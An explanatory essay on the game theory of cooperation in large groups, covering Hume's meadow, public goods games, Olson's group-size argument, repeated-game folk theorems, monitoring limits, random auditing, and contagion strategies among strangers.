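# Is large-scale cooperation stable? What game theory says about cooperation and competition among intelligent agents

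## Free-riding, and what it means for cooperation to be stable

Game theorists, economists, political scientists and evolutionary biologists who study cooperation in large groups all start from much the same problem. Each agent in a group would be better off if everyone contributed to a common good, such as clean air, a flood defence or a fishery that nobody overfishes, but would do even better if only the others contributed. Free-riding means enjoying a common good without contributing to it. Some argue that intelligent agents can find a strategy, rule or arrangement that keeps nearly everyone contributing, however large the group becomes. Others argue that free-riding eventually prevails, and does so faster in larger groups.

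The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea of free-riding back to Plato, but later writers keep returning to an example from David Hume. In *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can easily learn what the other intends, and each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand owners could not manage it. They would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

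A thousand owners struggle to drain the meadow partly because so many people are hard to organize, and partly because probably none of them is pivotal. An owner is pivotal if his own choice decides whether the meadow gets drained, as each owner's does when there are only two. Hume's remedy was government, because magistrates have an immediate interest in seeing the work done and can make the others do it.

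### The public goods game

The standard model of the problem is the public goods game. Each of n players holds one unit and decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep it or contribute it. The rules multiply the contributions by a number r and divide the result equally among all n players, including those who kept their unit. If c is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who does not, then

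payoff = 1 − c + (r/n) × total contributions.

The per-capita return, r/n, is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit she contributes. The game poses a problem when 1 < r < n, because each contributed unit then produces more than one unit for the group but returns less than one to the contributor.

Take four players and r = 2, so that the per-capita return is one half. One player's position is then as follows.

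| Others who contribute | Her payoff if she keeps | Her payoff if she contributes | Group total if she keeps | Group total if she contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

In every row, she gains half a unit by keeping hers, and the group loses a whole one. More generally, contributing changes her own payoff by r/n − 1, which is negative, and the group's total by r − 1, which is positive. Neither figure depends on what the others do, so keeping is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever anyone else chooses. If all four players reason this way, they end up with 1 unit each, when they could have had 2 each by all contributing. Not contributing is usually called defecting, and universal defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which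 no player gains by changing only her own.

The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, sets out Russell Hardin's version of this game, which is identical up to a constant. A herdsman who is certain that everyone else will hold back still gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, and may well gain more than he would on a crowded one. Taylor points out that the argument is commonly misread as saying that herdsmen ruin the pasture because each expects the others to ruin it anyway.

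With two players, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player either cooperates or defects. A player's highest payoff comes from defecting against a cooperator (1.75 when r = 1.5), followed by mutual cooperation (1.5), mutual defection (1), and cooperating against a defector (0.75). Talking beforehand doesn't help if promises aren't binding, because a player who had a reason to defect still has it after promising to cooperate.

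Two people can escape a dilemma in a way that a large group can't, because each can punish the other for cheating without hurting anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of trading my car for your $5,000. Each of us would like to end up with both, but if you try to keep the money, I keep the car. Now suppose a few hundred people are paying for a common good and some others are not. The payers can stop paying in protest, but then they lose the good themselves and deprive each other of it, along with the people who weren't paying.

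### Olson's argument about group size

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that even rational people who agree on a common interest will not act to achieve it unless their group is small, or something coerces or separately rewards them. Political scientists had previously taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it.

By his test, a group will get the good without any organisation if one member's own benefit exceeds the whole cost, because she will then buy it alone. Equivalently, her share of the group's total benefit must be larger than the cost divided by that total. If a good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group, any member who receives more than a tenth of the benefit will buy it herself and let everyone else free-ride. When all n members benefit equally, each one's share is 1/n, so the condition becomes n < 10.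 This is the public goods game with r = 10, in which a member gains by contributing if r is greater than n.

Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Inequality makes a group more likely to have one, since an owner of vast estates gains far more from a cut in property taxes than someone with a cottage, and may campaign for it alone. But once the largest beneficiary has provided as much of the good as she wants, smaller beneficiaries have no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO.

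In slightly larger groups, where no one will contribute alone but members still notice what the others do, he thought people might or might not cooperate. In very large groups, he expected no cooperation without "selective incentives", which are rewards for individuals who contribute or penalties for those who don't.

Olson gave several reasons why larger groups find it harder to act together. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, any one member or small subset is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost, and the cost of organising (finding people, bargaining with them, running an office) rises. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes an earlier version of the argument from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will put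 a great deal of energy into securing it, while the thousand will resist weakly.

### What stays fixed as the group grows

The claim that larger groups do worse is hard to assess because a group cannot grow while everything else stays the same. Taylor says Olson's claim about shrinking benefits is undecidable without specifying the kind of good and what stays constant. In the public goods game, the two natural candidates to hold constant are r and r/n, and they lead to quite different large groups.

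| Players | r = 2: per-capita return | r = 2: payoff if all contribute | r = 2: fewest contributors who gain | r/n = 0.5: per-capita return | r/n = 0.5: payoff if all contribute | r/n = 0.5: fewest contributors who gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 51 | 0.5 | 50 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 501 | 0.5 | 500 | 3 |

The columns for "fewest contributors who gain" give the smallest number of players who would each do better than under universal defection if they all contributed and nobody else did. With r fixed, a contributor in a group of a thousand gets back almost nothing from her own contribution, and more than half the group must contribute before the contributors gain. With r/n fixed, she loses half a unit by contributing whatever the group's size, the gain from full cooperation grows with the group, and three contributors are always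 enough for each of them to gain.

Both cases occur in practice. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) distinguish them by whether the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. Suppose members of a university department buy $500 computer terminals that everyone may use, and the number needed grows in proportion to the membership. If one terminal supplies a tenth of what a department of ten needs, a member must value full access at more than $5,000 for buying one to be worthwhile. In a department of a hundred, the same terminal supplies only a hundredth of what is needed, so she must value full access at more than $50,000. Olson's argument applies to goods like this. A bridge or a campaign for a new law, however, costs the same no matter how many people benefit, so a person deciding whether to pay for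 one has no reason to care how many others will enjoy it.

For such goods, a larger group can even have an advantage. Oliver and Marwell imagine that one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay a network connection fee alone. The chance that a group of n contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of ten, a little over 60% for a hundred, and nearly 100% for a thousand. They also find that a larger group may need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and every user would give $5, it takes 25 of them to buy it. If the amounts users would give are instead normally distributed around $5 with a standard deviation of $1, the most generous 20 suffice in a group of a hundred, 17 in a group of a thousand, and 16 in a group of ten thousand, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people.

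Oliver and Marwell conclude that Olson's claim about group size is either tautological or wrong, which seems too harsh. Olson had considered goods whose cost stays constant, and in a long footnote he dismissed them as unimportant in practice, because the lone provider buys only what suits her while the amount best for the group rises with every newcomer. Large groups therefore often get something, as the critics argue, but may still get far too little, which was Olson's point. The critics' favourable cases also depend on someone who gains by providing the good alone. No such person exists in the public goods game with r < n, and in a single round no one has a reason to contribute in either half of the table.

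Esteban and Ray reject a different assumption, that each further unit of effort is no more burdensome than the one before. They model groups competing for a prize, where a member's marginal cost of effort rises as she gives more. If it rises at least in proportion to effort, as it does when total cost is quadratic, larger groups are more likely to win, even when the members must divide the prize among themselves. A thousand people giving an hour each sacrifice less in total than ten people giving a hundred hours each. Individuals still give less in a larger group, and their combined effort still falls short of what would be best for them. But the group's chance of winning depends on that combined effort, which can still be greater than a smaller group's.

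Olson's pessimism about large groups still holds in one respect, which is that the costs of organisation rise with group size. Taylor accepts this as true in very many cases. The size effect he takes most seriously is that conditional cooperation, in which people contribute as long as enough others do, is harder to keep up in larger groups. Olson's model could not represent this effect because it covered only a single decision. Laboratory evidence is more favourable to large groups than Olson's argument, since Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found that groups of up to 100 people could provide a public good much as small groups did.

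### Collective action problems that are not prisoner's dilemmas

Taylor defines a collective action problem as any situation in which rational individual choices can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other available one. This includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also games in which nobody has a dominant strategy. Many writers treat "collective action problem" and "prisoner's dilemma" as the same thing, which Taylor objects to.

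One of these is Chicken. In Taylor's version, each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 2 and the defector gets 4. The best reply to a defector is now to cooperate, which earns 2 instead of 1. Two landowners who would each repair a shared dam alone if necessary are playing something like Chicken. Each would rather the other did it, and if both wait too long, the dam fails. Olson's privileged groups, in which at least one member would provide the good alone, are therefore less reliable than they look. A single such member will probably provide the good, but two may each wait for the other to do it.

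In an Assurance game, a class that includes the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 1 and the defector gets 2. Neither player wants to free-ride. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, and defects if she does not. Taylor doesn't count Assurance games as collective action problems, because he thinks rational players will settle on the equilibrium they all prefer. Jon Elster, whose definitions Taylor is revising, did count them, though as less serious problems. Elster's view seems safer for large groups, where a player has to be confident that many strangers will cooperate. An arrangement that turns a prisoner's dilemma into an Assurance game removes the temptation to free-ride, leaving only doubt about whether others will cooperate.

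### The discount factor

Under most of the arrangements that might sustain cooperation, a player contributes today because of what will happen later if she does not, so it matters how much she cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. One unit in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 units when δ is 0.9 and 100 units when δ is 0.99. The more patient a player is, the more she has to lose if cooperation breaks down.

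Impatience can also ruin a common resource without any free-riding. Taylor considers a hunter with the sole right to a stock of whales. If he discounts the future steeply enough compared with the rate at which whales reproduce, the best choice by his own preferences is to hunt them to extinction. Hume put impatience at the root of the whole difficulty. He thought people prefer what is near to what is remote, even when they know that the remote thing is worth more. He observed that a man who plans a year ahead resolves to choose the greater good but wavers as the moment approaches, which a player with a constant δ would never do.

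### What "stable" can mean

Whether cooperation is stable depends on what is supposed to disturb it. Four kinds of disturbance matter, and each gives a different test.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no single player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Universal defection is an equilibrium in a single round of the public goods game because a player who switches to contributing gets r/n instead of 1. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium, since with four players and r = 2, a player who defects while the others contribute raises her payoff from 2 to 2.5.

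The coalition test allows several players to change their strategies together. Universal defection fails this test because three of the four players can agree to contribute and receive 1.5 each instead of 1. But each of those three would gain another half unit by backing out, so their agreement fails the Nash test. The coalition test's usefulness therefore depends on whether a group can hold its members to an agreement.

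The invasion test comes from evolutionary theory, where strategies spread because they earn more, whether or not anyone has reasoned about them. In this test, a large population forms groups at random to play the game. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, it drives out any rare alternative. It is neutrally stable if no rare alternative can beat it, though some may do equally well and spread by chance. When the game is played only once, defection is evolutionarily stable, since a rare contributor earns r/n while the defectors in her group earn 1 + r/n.

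The last test is whether an arrangement survives small mistakes. Players misjudge, forget and press the wrong button, and an arrangement that works when nobody makes a mistake may collapse after one. Universal defection passes this test, because if somebody contributes by accident, nobody else has a reason to behave differently.

Universal defection therefore passes three of the four tests in a single round. For each proposed remedy to free-riding, we need to ask which tests cooperation passes with the remedy in place, and whether it still passes them as n grows.

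The answers can differ. The economists Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) give an example in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. A group plays a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round everyone sees one public signal, which is good if every player cooperated and bad if even one defected. As long as nobody errs, each player is pivotal for the signal, just as each of Hume's two neighbours was for the meadow. The players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating after a bad signal. This requires the same patience from ten players as from ten million, so cooperation passes the Nash test at any group size.

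Now suppose each player accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all n players mean to cooperate, the chance of a bad signal is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same expression that gave the chance of finding a willing payer in Oliver and Marwell's large groups. That chance is about 10% with ten players, 63% with a hundred and over 99.99% with a thousand. With a thousand players, the signal is bad in almost every round whether or not anyone free-rides, so a threat that depends on it no longer gives anyone a reason to contribute.

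## Repeated play: how much information threats need in a large group

Hume's two neighbours could rely on each other because each could threaten to abandon the meadow if the other didn't do his part. A thousand owners who have to clear the ditches every year can try the same threat. Suppose they all follow the rule "contribute until anyone fails to, then never again", which game theorists call grim trigger. An owner who skips a year saves himself some work but loses the use of a drained meadow for good.

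### When "never again" is enough

In the public goods game, each player gets r per round if everyone contributes. A player who keeps her unit gains 1 − r/n in that round. From then on everyone gets 1 per round instead of r, so she loses r − 1 in every later round. Losing one unit in every round from the next one onwards is as bad as losing δ/(1 − δ) units today. The threat therefore works if

(r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − r/n,

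which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

With four players and r = 2, the threshold is 1/3. For larger groups, the threshold depends on whether r or r/n stays fixed as n grows.

| Players | Lowest δ that works if r = 2 | Lowest δ that works if r/n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |

With r fixed, the threshold rises with group size but never exceeds 1/r, which is one half here and requires little patience. With r/n fixed, larger groups need less patience, because the gain from defecting stays at half a unit while the loss from a breakdown in cooperation grows with the group. So size alone doesn't destroy cooperation if everyone can see what everyone else did.

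This is a special case of the folk theorem. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. They play their parts until someone deviates, then switch to that equilibrium forever. The punishment is credible in the sense that no single player gains by departing from it, since universal defection is already an equilibrium of the one-round game.

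*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her. Forcing a player down to that minimum may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so in groups of more than two they punish for a limited time and are then rewarded for it. The extension makes no difference in the public goods game. A player who keeps her unit always gets at least 1, and "never again" already holds her to exactly 1. No punishment can be harsher, so the thresholds in the table are the lowest at which any strategy can sustain full contribution.

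In markets, demand may similarly have to grow with the group. According to *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984), when firms each choose how much to produce, the folk theorem still holds as the number of firms increases without limit only if demand increases at the same rate. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that the situation is different when firms compete on price, because a firm that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market. If the market grows with the number of firms, the temptation to cheat grows too.

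The threat also needs an open-ended future. If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to contribute in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-last round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small chance of irrationality can prevent this. If each player thinks it just possible that another would carry out a pointless punishment, a long but finite game can come close to any outcome of the infinite one, depending on the kind of irrationality the players suspect.

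A more serious difficulty is that "never again" punishes everyone. If one owner in a thousand skips a year, the other 999 are supposed to give up a drained meadow forever. They would all rather forgive him, and he knows it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that players who can renegotiate after a defection may not carry out a punishment that hurts the punishers, and shows that this strictly limits cooperation in many games. The rule does well on the coalition test until somebody defects, because players who defect together lose one another's contributions and so each gain less than a lone defector would. After a defection, however, the whole group can gain by agreeing to ignore it.

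Players don't always need to see everyone themselves. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) considers players who observe only their neighbours in a network and pass on the names of defectors, but may lie about them. A folk theorem holds for any number of players if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. A ring meets this condition, but a star does not, because the player at its centre can cut the others off from one another. Players may need to be extremely patient, though. In a ring of a thousand players, Benso's protocol sets aside almost two million rounds to spread a name reliably.

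### What mistakes do to the threat

So far we have assumed that players never contribute less than they intend to. If each player accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, four players following "never again" will cooperate for about 25 rounds on average before the first mistake. A thousand players will almost certainly stop cooperating after the first round, since the chance that none of them makes a mistake in that round is only about 0.00004.

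The players could forgive more readily, for example by stopping for ten rounds and then starting again. Mistakes would then do less damage, but players still wouldn't have enough reason to contribute. If the group learns only whether everybody contributed, a player's contribution changes what the group learns only when the other 999 all contribute. With r = 2 and δ = 0.99, all future cooperation is worth 99 units to her, but the others all contribute so rarely that contributing saves her only about 0.004 of a unit on average, and she gives up almost a whole unit to do it.

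Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome even when they see only a noisy public signal. Their main condition is that, for suitable patterns of play, the signal can distinguish one player's deviation from another's. A list of who contributed meets this condition even if it contains errors, but a published total doesn't when everyone is supposed to contribute, because one missing unit looks the same whoever kept it.

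But this theorem holds the number of players fixed while δ approaches 1. Players who are patient by any ordinary standard may still not be patient enough for a group of a thousand. To learn what happens in large groups, we need to know how fast patience or information must increase as players join.

### One player among many

Economists first studied this question by holding patience fixed and letting the group grow. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1980), Edward Green showed that individual firms in a market with many competitors are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless extraordinarily precise information is available. If the only evidence of cheating is a slightly lower price, and prices also move for other reasons, nobody can tell that one small firm has cheated.

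Watching each player separately may not solve the problem, as Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* In their model, one large player faces many small ones and can observe each of them individually, with some noise. If the large player has only a limited number of possible actions, each small player still becomes negligible as their number grows. Hume's magistrate would be in this position if he could only raise or lower a tax on everyone, because he could not respond to each of a thousand owners separately, however good his records were.

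Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, quantify the effect using differential privacy, a measure computer scientists developed to check that published statistics reveal little about any one person. A signal is differentially private, with parameters ε and γ, if a change in one player's action changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. When both parameters are small, a player can cheat with little risk of being noticed.

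Their argument is short. Scale payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and count future payoffs as an average per round. A player who deviates once changes the signal so little that her expected future average falls by at most about ε + γ. The future as a whole weighs δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present round. In equilibrium, then, no player can be giving up more than

η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

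in any round by not doing what is best for her in that round. If ε and γ approach zero as the group grows, play approaches an equilibrium of the one-round game, which for the public goods game means that nobody contributes.

For example, suppose a million players with δ = 0.99 see the share who contributed, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. One player changes the true share by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The formula implies that nobody gives up more than about 5% of the range of possible payoffs on average. With r = 2, a player gives up about a third of that range by contributing, so each player contributes at most about one time in six. This result assumes that the error stays at one percentage point as the group grows. If the players saw a head count that was off by only one or two, a single defection would remain visible in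 a group of any size.

### Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit

Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience, information and group size vary together. They assume that the possible payoffs in a round stay within a range ū regardless of group size, and that players make mistakes independently of one another. Whatever a player means to do, she ends up taking each possible action with probability at least π. If π = 0.1, a player who means to contribute her unit keeps it at least one time in ten, and vice versa. The public signal can depend only on what players actually did.

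They measure the information in the signal by its channel capacity, C, which is the most that seeing the signal in one round can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what all the players did. C cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of values the signal can take, so for a yes-or-no signal it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Because players err independently, the amounts of information the signal gives about each player add up to at most this total. With N players, that is at most C/N per player on average. The average can be lower. Suppose two players each contribute with probability one half, and the signal shows only whether the number of contributions is odd or even. The signal then gives information about the pair but none about either player alone.

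If the average player's choice greatly changed the probabilities of different signals, the signal would reveal a lot about what she did. It reveals little, so her choice must have little influence on those probabilities. The factor κ(π), which is larger when mistakes are rarer, converts the limit on information into a limit on influence.

The proof uses a result from *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) on how strongly a small influence can motivate a patient player. With δ = 0.99, a player cares mainly about the next hundred rounds or so. If the others review her record every hundred rounds, chance alone moves the record by around √100 = 10, so her action in any one round decides the review about one time in ten. Skipping one round gains her about a hundredth of what is at stake. Patience therefore makes a threat about ten times as strong, whereas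 earlier proofs had allowed for a hundred times.

Putting the steps together, they prove that in every Nash equilibrium the average player sacrifices at most

ε = √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ) × κ(π) × ū, where κ(π) = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π.

This ε is an amount of payoff and is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy. A player's sacrifice is how much she could gain in the current round by switching to her best action for that round.

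If the signal is yes-or-no, δ = 0.99 and π = 0.1, then κ is about 11.3, and ε is about 0.094ū for a million players and 0.0094ū for 100 million. If r = 2, a player's payoff ranges from almost 0, when only she contributes, to almost 3, when everyone but her contributes, so ū is about 3. Each contributor gives up about 1, so ε is also the largest share of players who can be contributing on purpose.

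| Players | ε | Largest share who can be contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.94ū | no limit |
| 100,000 | 0.30ū | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094ū | 28% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0094ū | 2.8% |

The limit starts to rule out full contribution at about 79,000 players. The shares are averages over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their improvement on earlier results doesn't apply to any single round.

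These figures are upper limits, and the true ones could be much lower. If players err only 1% of the time, the formula permits full contribution in groups of up to about 12 million, yet a signal that shows only whether everyone contributed is useless in a group of a thousand. The gap arises because the theorem covers every yes-or-no signal, including much better ones, such as whether contributions passed some well-chosen level. The theorem is most informative about how the requirements grow with the group. With a signal of fixed size, 1/(1 − δ) must rise at least in proportion to the number of players. A million players in the example need a δ of at least 0.9992, and 100 million need at least 0.999992.

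The alternative is for the group to learn more as it grows. With δ = 0.99 and π = 0.1, the group needs at least one yes-or-no answer per round for every 79,000 players. Many of the signals economists usually study don't provide even that. A market price, the state of a fishery or the output of a team reveals only a limited amount, however many people affect it. Ratings on eBay and Airbnb provide more because each seller or host has a separate one. Random pairwise encounters also generate enough information in total, since each player sees what her partner did, but that information is scattered among strangers.

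A central coordinator can't get around the limit without better information. The limit holds even if a mediator alone sees the signal and privately tells each player what to do, because it depends on how much anyone can learn about individuals from that signal.

The limit applies to the average player, so a large group can still cooperate if only a few of its members are tempted to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers. The buyers want to buy if the seller provides high quality, and only the seller has a reason to cheat. A single signal about the seller is then enough for any number of buyers, and with π = 0.1, a δ of about 0.59 suffices. This exception does not apply to a public good to which everyone must contribute.

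The limit also depends heavily on mistakes being independent. If members of small groups err together, the limit loosens in proportion to group size. If one cause, such as a flood, can make everyone fail at once, the limit no longer tightens as the number of players grows. Real mistakes are probably somewhere in between. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether a version of their result holds under a weaker assumption.

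### Auditing individuals

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their impossibility result isn't far too pessimistic by finding an arrangement, random auditing, that works with nearly as little information as the theorem requires. In each round, every player is audited with some probability, and an audit publicly reveals who she is and whether she contributed.

Suppose a player who keeps her unit has a 1% chance of being caught. She gains about 1 by keeping it, since only a tiny part of it would have come back to her. The threat deters her if she would lose more than about 100 when caught. This calculation is the same in a town of a thousand people as in a country of 100 million. Random mistakes don't change it, because they make free-riding less profitable and less detectable by the same proportion.

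In a pure public goods game, the players can't exclude an offender from the good or fine her. They can still punish her by letting some other players contribute less often in later rounds while she keeps contributing, so that she provides more of the good than they do. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a public goods game with a fixed cost of contributing, the players can favour any subset of the group in this way.

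The proof divides the game into long blocks of rounds. During each block, each player accumulates promised rewards and penalties based only on signals about her own actions, and the other players deliver them in the next block. Occasionally a player has such a run of good or bad luck that her total exceeds what the others can deliver in the next block. The scheme can then no longer motivate her, and everyone's behaviour has to change for the rest of the current block.

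This is more likely to happen to somebody when there are more players. But the chance of it happening to any one player falls exponentially as blocks get longer, so modestly longer blocks are enough to compensate. With a fixed audit probability, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow only a little faster than the logarithm of N, and going from a million players to 100 million raises that logarithm by a third. The number of audits does rise in proportion to the population. Auditing 1% of 100 million players, for example, takes a million audits per round.

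In terms of total information, cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is very large, and auditing can sustain it when (1 − δ)N ln(N)/C is close to zero. The two expressions differ only by a factor of ln N, which is about 14 for a million players, so the results give nearly the same requirement for how patience and information must grow with group size. Neither result gives an exact threshold for a particular group, and the auditing result requires a separate signal about each player.

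### Punishing everyone

Price wars, strikes and Hume's "abandoning of the whole project" punish the innocent along with the guilty, so nobody needs to find out who was responsible. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such punishments can't sustain cooperation in a large group unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players.

The best collective punishment makes everyone suffer if the number of contributions falls below some threshold. Suppose 10,000 players all mean to contribute, but each fails 10% of the time. They will make 9,000 contributions on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If the threshold is 9,000, the group falls short about half the time, and one player who keeps her unit raises the chance of this by little more than one percentage point. To outweigh the unit she saves, the punishment must take about 75 units from her. But everyone is punished about half the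 time, so each player loses more than 37 units per round on average. With r = 2, each player gains only 1 unit per round from cooperation.

The group can instead set a threshold so low that the group rarely misses it by accident. Each player's influence on the result then becomes tiny too, though it shrinks more slowly than the chance of failure. Sugaya and Wolitzky divide the influence a player needs by the amount of accidental punishment the group can tolerate, and find that the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the mean must grow with √N. In this example, the threshold must be about ten standard deviations below the mean. A normally distributed quantity falls that far below its mean less than once in 10²² tries. Punishment this rare would have to be so severe to motivate anyone that players would need a δ within 10⁻²² of 1.

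Even knowing exactly who contributed doesn't help the players, because a collective punishment can only be on or off. The result also covers groups that split into two camps, where whatever is bad for one is good for the other. Conversely, sufficiently patient players who rarely make mistakes can sustain cooperation by punishing everyone only when every player fails at once. The patience required is again exponential in N, or a little more.

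Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the difference with the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel. It monitors how much each of its more than 7,000 producers sells, and together they account for over 90% of Canadian maple syrup. Producers who break its rules may face searches of their sugar shacks, impounding of their syrup, fines, legal action and eventually the seizure of their farms. They don't seem to comply out of fear of starting a price war. The fishers and herders in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources also rely on monitoring one another and penalising individuals.

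The cartel fits the theory, but it isn't evidence that 7,000 producers could manage by themselves. Seizing a farm requires a legal system, so the producers need magistrates, just as Hume thought a thousand owners would. Somebody also has to pay for the inspections. Sugaya and Wolitzky would like to see tests of the prediction that individual sanctions work far better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce.

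### Too many equilibria

When its conditions hold, a folk theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, and there are usually many others. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, players always defect if the discount factor δ is below one half. At exactly one half, many more equilibria appear, including permanent cooperation.

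In the public goods game, some of these equilibria include permanent free-riders. Suppose a thousand players, with r = 2 and δ = 0.9, see one another's actions perfectly. Of these, 600 named players contribute in every round and the other 400 never do, and the 600 will stop for good if any of them fails to contribute. Each contributor gets 1.2 per round, better than the 1 she would get if cooperation collapsed. If she kept her unit, she would gain just under 1 in that round but lose 0.2 in every later round, a loss worth 1.8 today, so she contributes. The 400 free-riders get 2.2 per round and have no reason to change.

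There are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways of choosing the 600 contributors, and each gives an equilibrium. All thousand players would rather be among the 400 who don't contribute. Each owner of Hume's meadow likewise looks for an excuse to leave the work to others, but here some players may succeed permanently. Patience doesn't settle who contributes, since more patient players can sustain even more lopsided arrangements. At δ = 0.998, as few as 501 players could be contributing while the rest benefit.

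Pai and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibria of repeated games "lose much of their predictive power" because there are so many of them. Everyone cooperates in some of these equilibria, while others are worse than anything in the one-round game. A player deciding whether to contribute needs to know which equilibrium the others are following, but the folk theorem doesn't explain how a thousand people would agree on one or learn it by trial and error. If most of them expect defection, defecting is the best reply, however patient they are.

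Larger groups may have more trouble sustaining cooperation through repeated play. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite simulations by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, and evolutionary models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, that suggest this. They also cite experiments by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni, including a version with public monitoring, which found that larger groups cooperated less.

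## Strangers: reputation and records in large populations

Hume's owners share the same meadow year after year, so they can punish someone next year for what he does this year. In a large market or city, people mostly deal with strangers they will never meet again. Someone who is cheated by a stranger can't retaliate later, so cooperation depends on whether other people will punish the cheater.

### Contagion

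Suppose a thousand players pair off at random every round to play a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can recognise her partner or learn anything about his past. The economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that such players can still cooperate. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the idea, a player who meets a defection defects on all her later partners. She can't find the person who cheated her, but each partner she defects on starts defecting too, and the defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

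Defection spreads quickly, because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until most players are defecting. In a population of a thousand, about 64% defect in the eleventh round and 98% in the thirteenth. A population of a million takes only ten rounds longer.

For this threat to work, players must be patient enough not to start a contagion, since they feel the full loss only after a dozen rounds or so. They must also be willing to spread one. A player whose partner has just cheated her could still cooperate with her next partner, which would slow the contagion and leave more cooperators for her to meet. Camera and Gioffrè (2022), in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, explain that δ must therefore lie between two limits. For the earlier prisoner's dilemma with r = 1.5, the limits are roughly as follows.

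| Population | Lowest δ at which nobody starts a contagion | Highest δ at which victims spread it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023) explain how Ellison got around the upper limit. After each round, a random event that everyone can see determines whether the punishment continues or everybody returns to cooperating. This makes the punishment milder, and if it will probably end soon anyway, a victim gains little by slowing its spread. Whenever players are patient enough, some probability of continuing is high enough to deter the first defection and low enough that victims still spread the punishment.

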